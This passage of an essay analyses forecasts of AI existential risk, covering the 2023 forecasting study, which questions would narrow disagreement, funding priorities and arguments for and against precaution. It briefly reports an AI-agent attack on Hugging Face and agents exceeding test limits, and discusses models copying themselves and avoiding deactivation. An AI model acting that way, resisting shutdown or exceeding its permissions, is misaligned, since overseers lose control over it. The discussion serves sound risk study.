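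The attacks would also have to be independent. If three attacks come from the same flaw in one company's training, the second and third add little evidence to the first. Three attacks by different companies' AIs, after each company had tried to fix the problem, would be much stronger evidence.

Evidence for the argument that AI is dangerous has to be stronger still. The earlier sceptic put the risk at 20% if the argument is right and zero otherwise, so to keep her overall estimate at 0.13%, she could give the argument at most a 0.65% chance of being right. To reach an overall estimate of 10%, she would have to raise that chance to 50%, which takes evidence about 153 times more likely if the argument is right than if it is wrong. No evidence of this kind can raise her overall estimate above 20%, because she thinks AGI would probably go well even if the argument is right.

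A low estimate also limits how likely a person can think she is to adopt a much higher one later, because it should already average over what she might learn. If someone whose estimate is 0.13% thinks there is a 5% chance that the next few years will persuade her that the risk is 10%, her estimate should already be at least 0.5%.

### The search for questions that 2030 will settle

The 2023 study looked for evidence that would bring sceptics and concerned participants closer together. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, mostly by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four questions. For each event, they estimated its probability and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's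 answers implied if the event didn't happen.

The organisers scored every question in two ways. The "value of information" measured how much a person should expect the answer to change her forecast. The "value of discrimination" measured how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant, and they calculated it for all 121 pairs. Both scores weight the effect of each answer by that answer's probability, so a question about a shocking event that nobody expects scores poorly. Both also use a logarithmic scale, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%.

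The leading question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". This question, in its longer or shorter version, was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best, about AI that writes and deploys new AI, was best for only seven.

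The organisers' worked example shows why even the leading question had so little effect. In it, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A no would narrow it to about 19. The organisers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap. By their logarithmic score, the expected reduction is 5.35%.

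Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten, but the sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 would reach 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential risk. The answer would make no difference to the median sceptic. Both groups thought they would learn nothing about the risk from US economic growth of 4% a year, or from a law requiring tests before companies deploy AI.

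Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares people's forecasts for several dangers, including one that seems unrelated to AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave that danger a 0.14% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, while the least worried third gave it 0.01%. If part of the gap comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general, news about AI won't remove that part.

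Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to infer from the lack of change in people's views. One argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak. Another had already argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can point to precedent. Both points are reasonable, but the first is weaker when the people who weren't persuaded have a poor record on the subject, as superforecasters do on AI progress.

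### How the leading question stands

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes a yes look more likely than the median sceptic's estimate of 1%. But the attack alone does not settle the question, because breaking into a company's systems is different from surviving independently, and METR's investigation of the agents is narrower than a finding that models have all three abilities.

Sceptics can still respond before the question is settled. Suppose that, after the attack, a sceptic with the median figures gives a yes a 30% chance. If the attack affects her estimate of the risk only through this question, her conditional forecasts imply that the estimate should be 30% of 1% plus 70% of 0.1%, or 0.37%. That is almost four times her original figure, though still far below the concerned group's.

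Superforecasters have already raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040, which shows that they have revised their views of its power. We can't tell from those forecasts whether they also think extinction is more likely. The clearest test would be to ask the 2023 sceptics for new estimates of extinction risk and compare any changes with the ones they predicted.

However, people may not react as they predict. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several lowered theirs during the study because governments had started to pay attention. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. Their median estimate of the risk if two increasingly deadly AI disasters occurred was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, but 17%, below their usual estimate, when they had an hour.

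### Where forecasters would spend the money

People who give a low estimate can still make AI risk a priority. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts said, before and after the 2022 tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000, and separately the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both times, they also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI received the largest share every time except in the superforecasters' final answers about the $50 billion, when it came second to nuclear weapons.

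Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if nuclear risk deserved more money in total. This fits their forecasts. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

These answers show how people would rank AI among existential risks, but not how much funding they would take from hospitals or schools to reduce the risk from AI. The 2023 sceptics came closer to answering that. One said "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

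### The case for precaution

The argument for precaution is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a large effort to prevent it. If the risk of human extinction is 0.1% and about 8 billion people are alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. The table is based on a research programme that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk, and it includes only people alive today.

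| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 80 | $125 million |

Rich countries often accept safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. By that standard, the programme looks like good value at a risk of 0.1% but not at one in a million, so someone with a low estimate needs to know roughly how low it is. The one hundredth figure is also a guess, and if the research achieved nothing, the programme would be a waste at any level of risk.

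A forecaster who relies on AI going well has a further reason to support precautions, because her estimate may already assume them. In an earlier example, a forecaster reached a 1.2% risk from misaligned AGI partly by giving people a 70% chance of correcting an AI's bad goals in time. If governments and companies cut the monitoring that makes this possible and the chance falls to 40%, the risk doubles to 2.4%, so she can't cite her original estimate as a reason for the cuts.

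Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely soon may do best to track progress and agree in advance on what would trigger a stronger response. If she expects AGI to come from an unknown design, safety research on today's language models will also be less useful to her than to someone who expects AGI to resemble them. A forecaster who relies on a long delay has more reason to limit which decisions people hand over to AI, since the delay depends partly on those choices.

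### Objections to precaution

Delaying AGI as a precaution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by one year would lead to 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the people alive today. For a forecaster who puts the risk of existential catastrophe given AGI at 0.13%, the delay would have to remove more than half of that risk to save more lives than it lost. For one who puts it at 10%, removing one hundredth of the risk would be enough. A forecaster with a low estimate can therefore support research but oppose delay.

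The result changes if future people count as well. Extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, while a delay would do most of them very little harm. Someone who gives future generations much weight could therefore favour a delay even at 0.13%.

Critics also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. AI companies, universities and some governments already fund AI safety work, and researchers can't directly study a technology that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious objection to funding research on imagined systems. It is weaker for research on failures that already happen, such as agents going outside the limits of a test, if some of the same causes will be present in future AGI.

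The most general objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses can justify almost anything. If a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless you give him $10, the expected loss may seem to justify paying, however unlikely the threat is. If you doubt him, he can threaten a larger loss. This is a good reason to ignore a probability that somebody chose only because it isn't zero, but not to ignore a probability of 0.1%, which is far higher than many risks that people insure against.

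It is hard to tell which kind of figure 0.1% is. When the question's format changed, the public's median answer fell by a factor of about 600,000, and so did any expected loss calculated from it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness, so a single probability isn't always the best tool. It gives the example of a die that a person has only partly seen. One side has a star, three might have one, and two don't. The person has grounds to believe that one side in six has a star, but it is plausible that as many as four do.

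A sceptic and a worried researcher might agree that there is little direct evidence that AGI would cause a catastrophe and little that rules one out. That agreement would help a government decide whether to pay for research that could reduce the uncertainty. It would help less with deciding whether to delay AGI, because the government would still have to choose how much weight to give to plausible but unproven outcomes.
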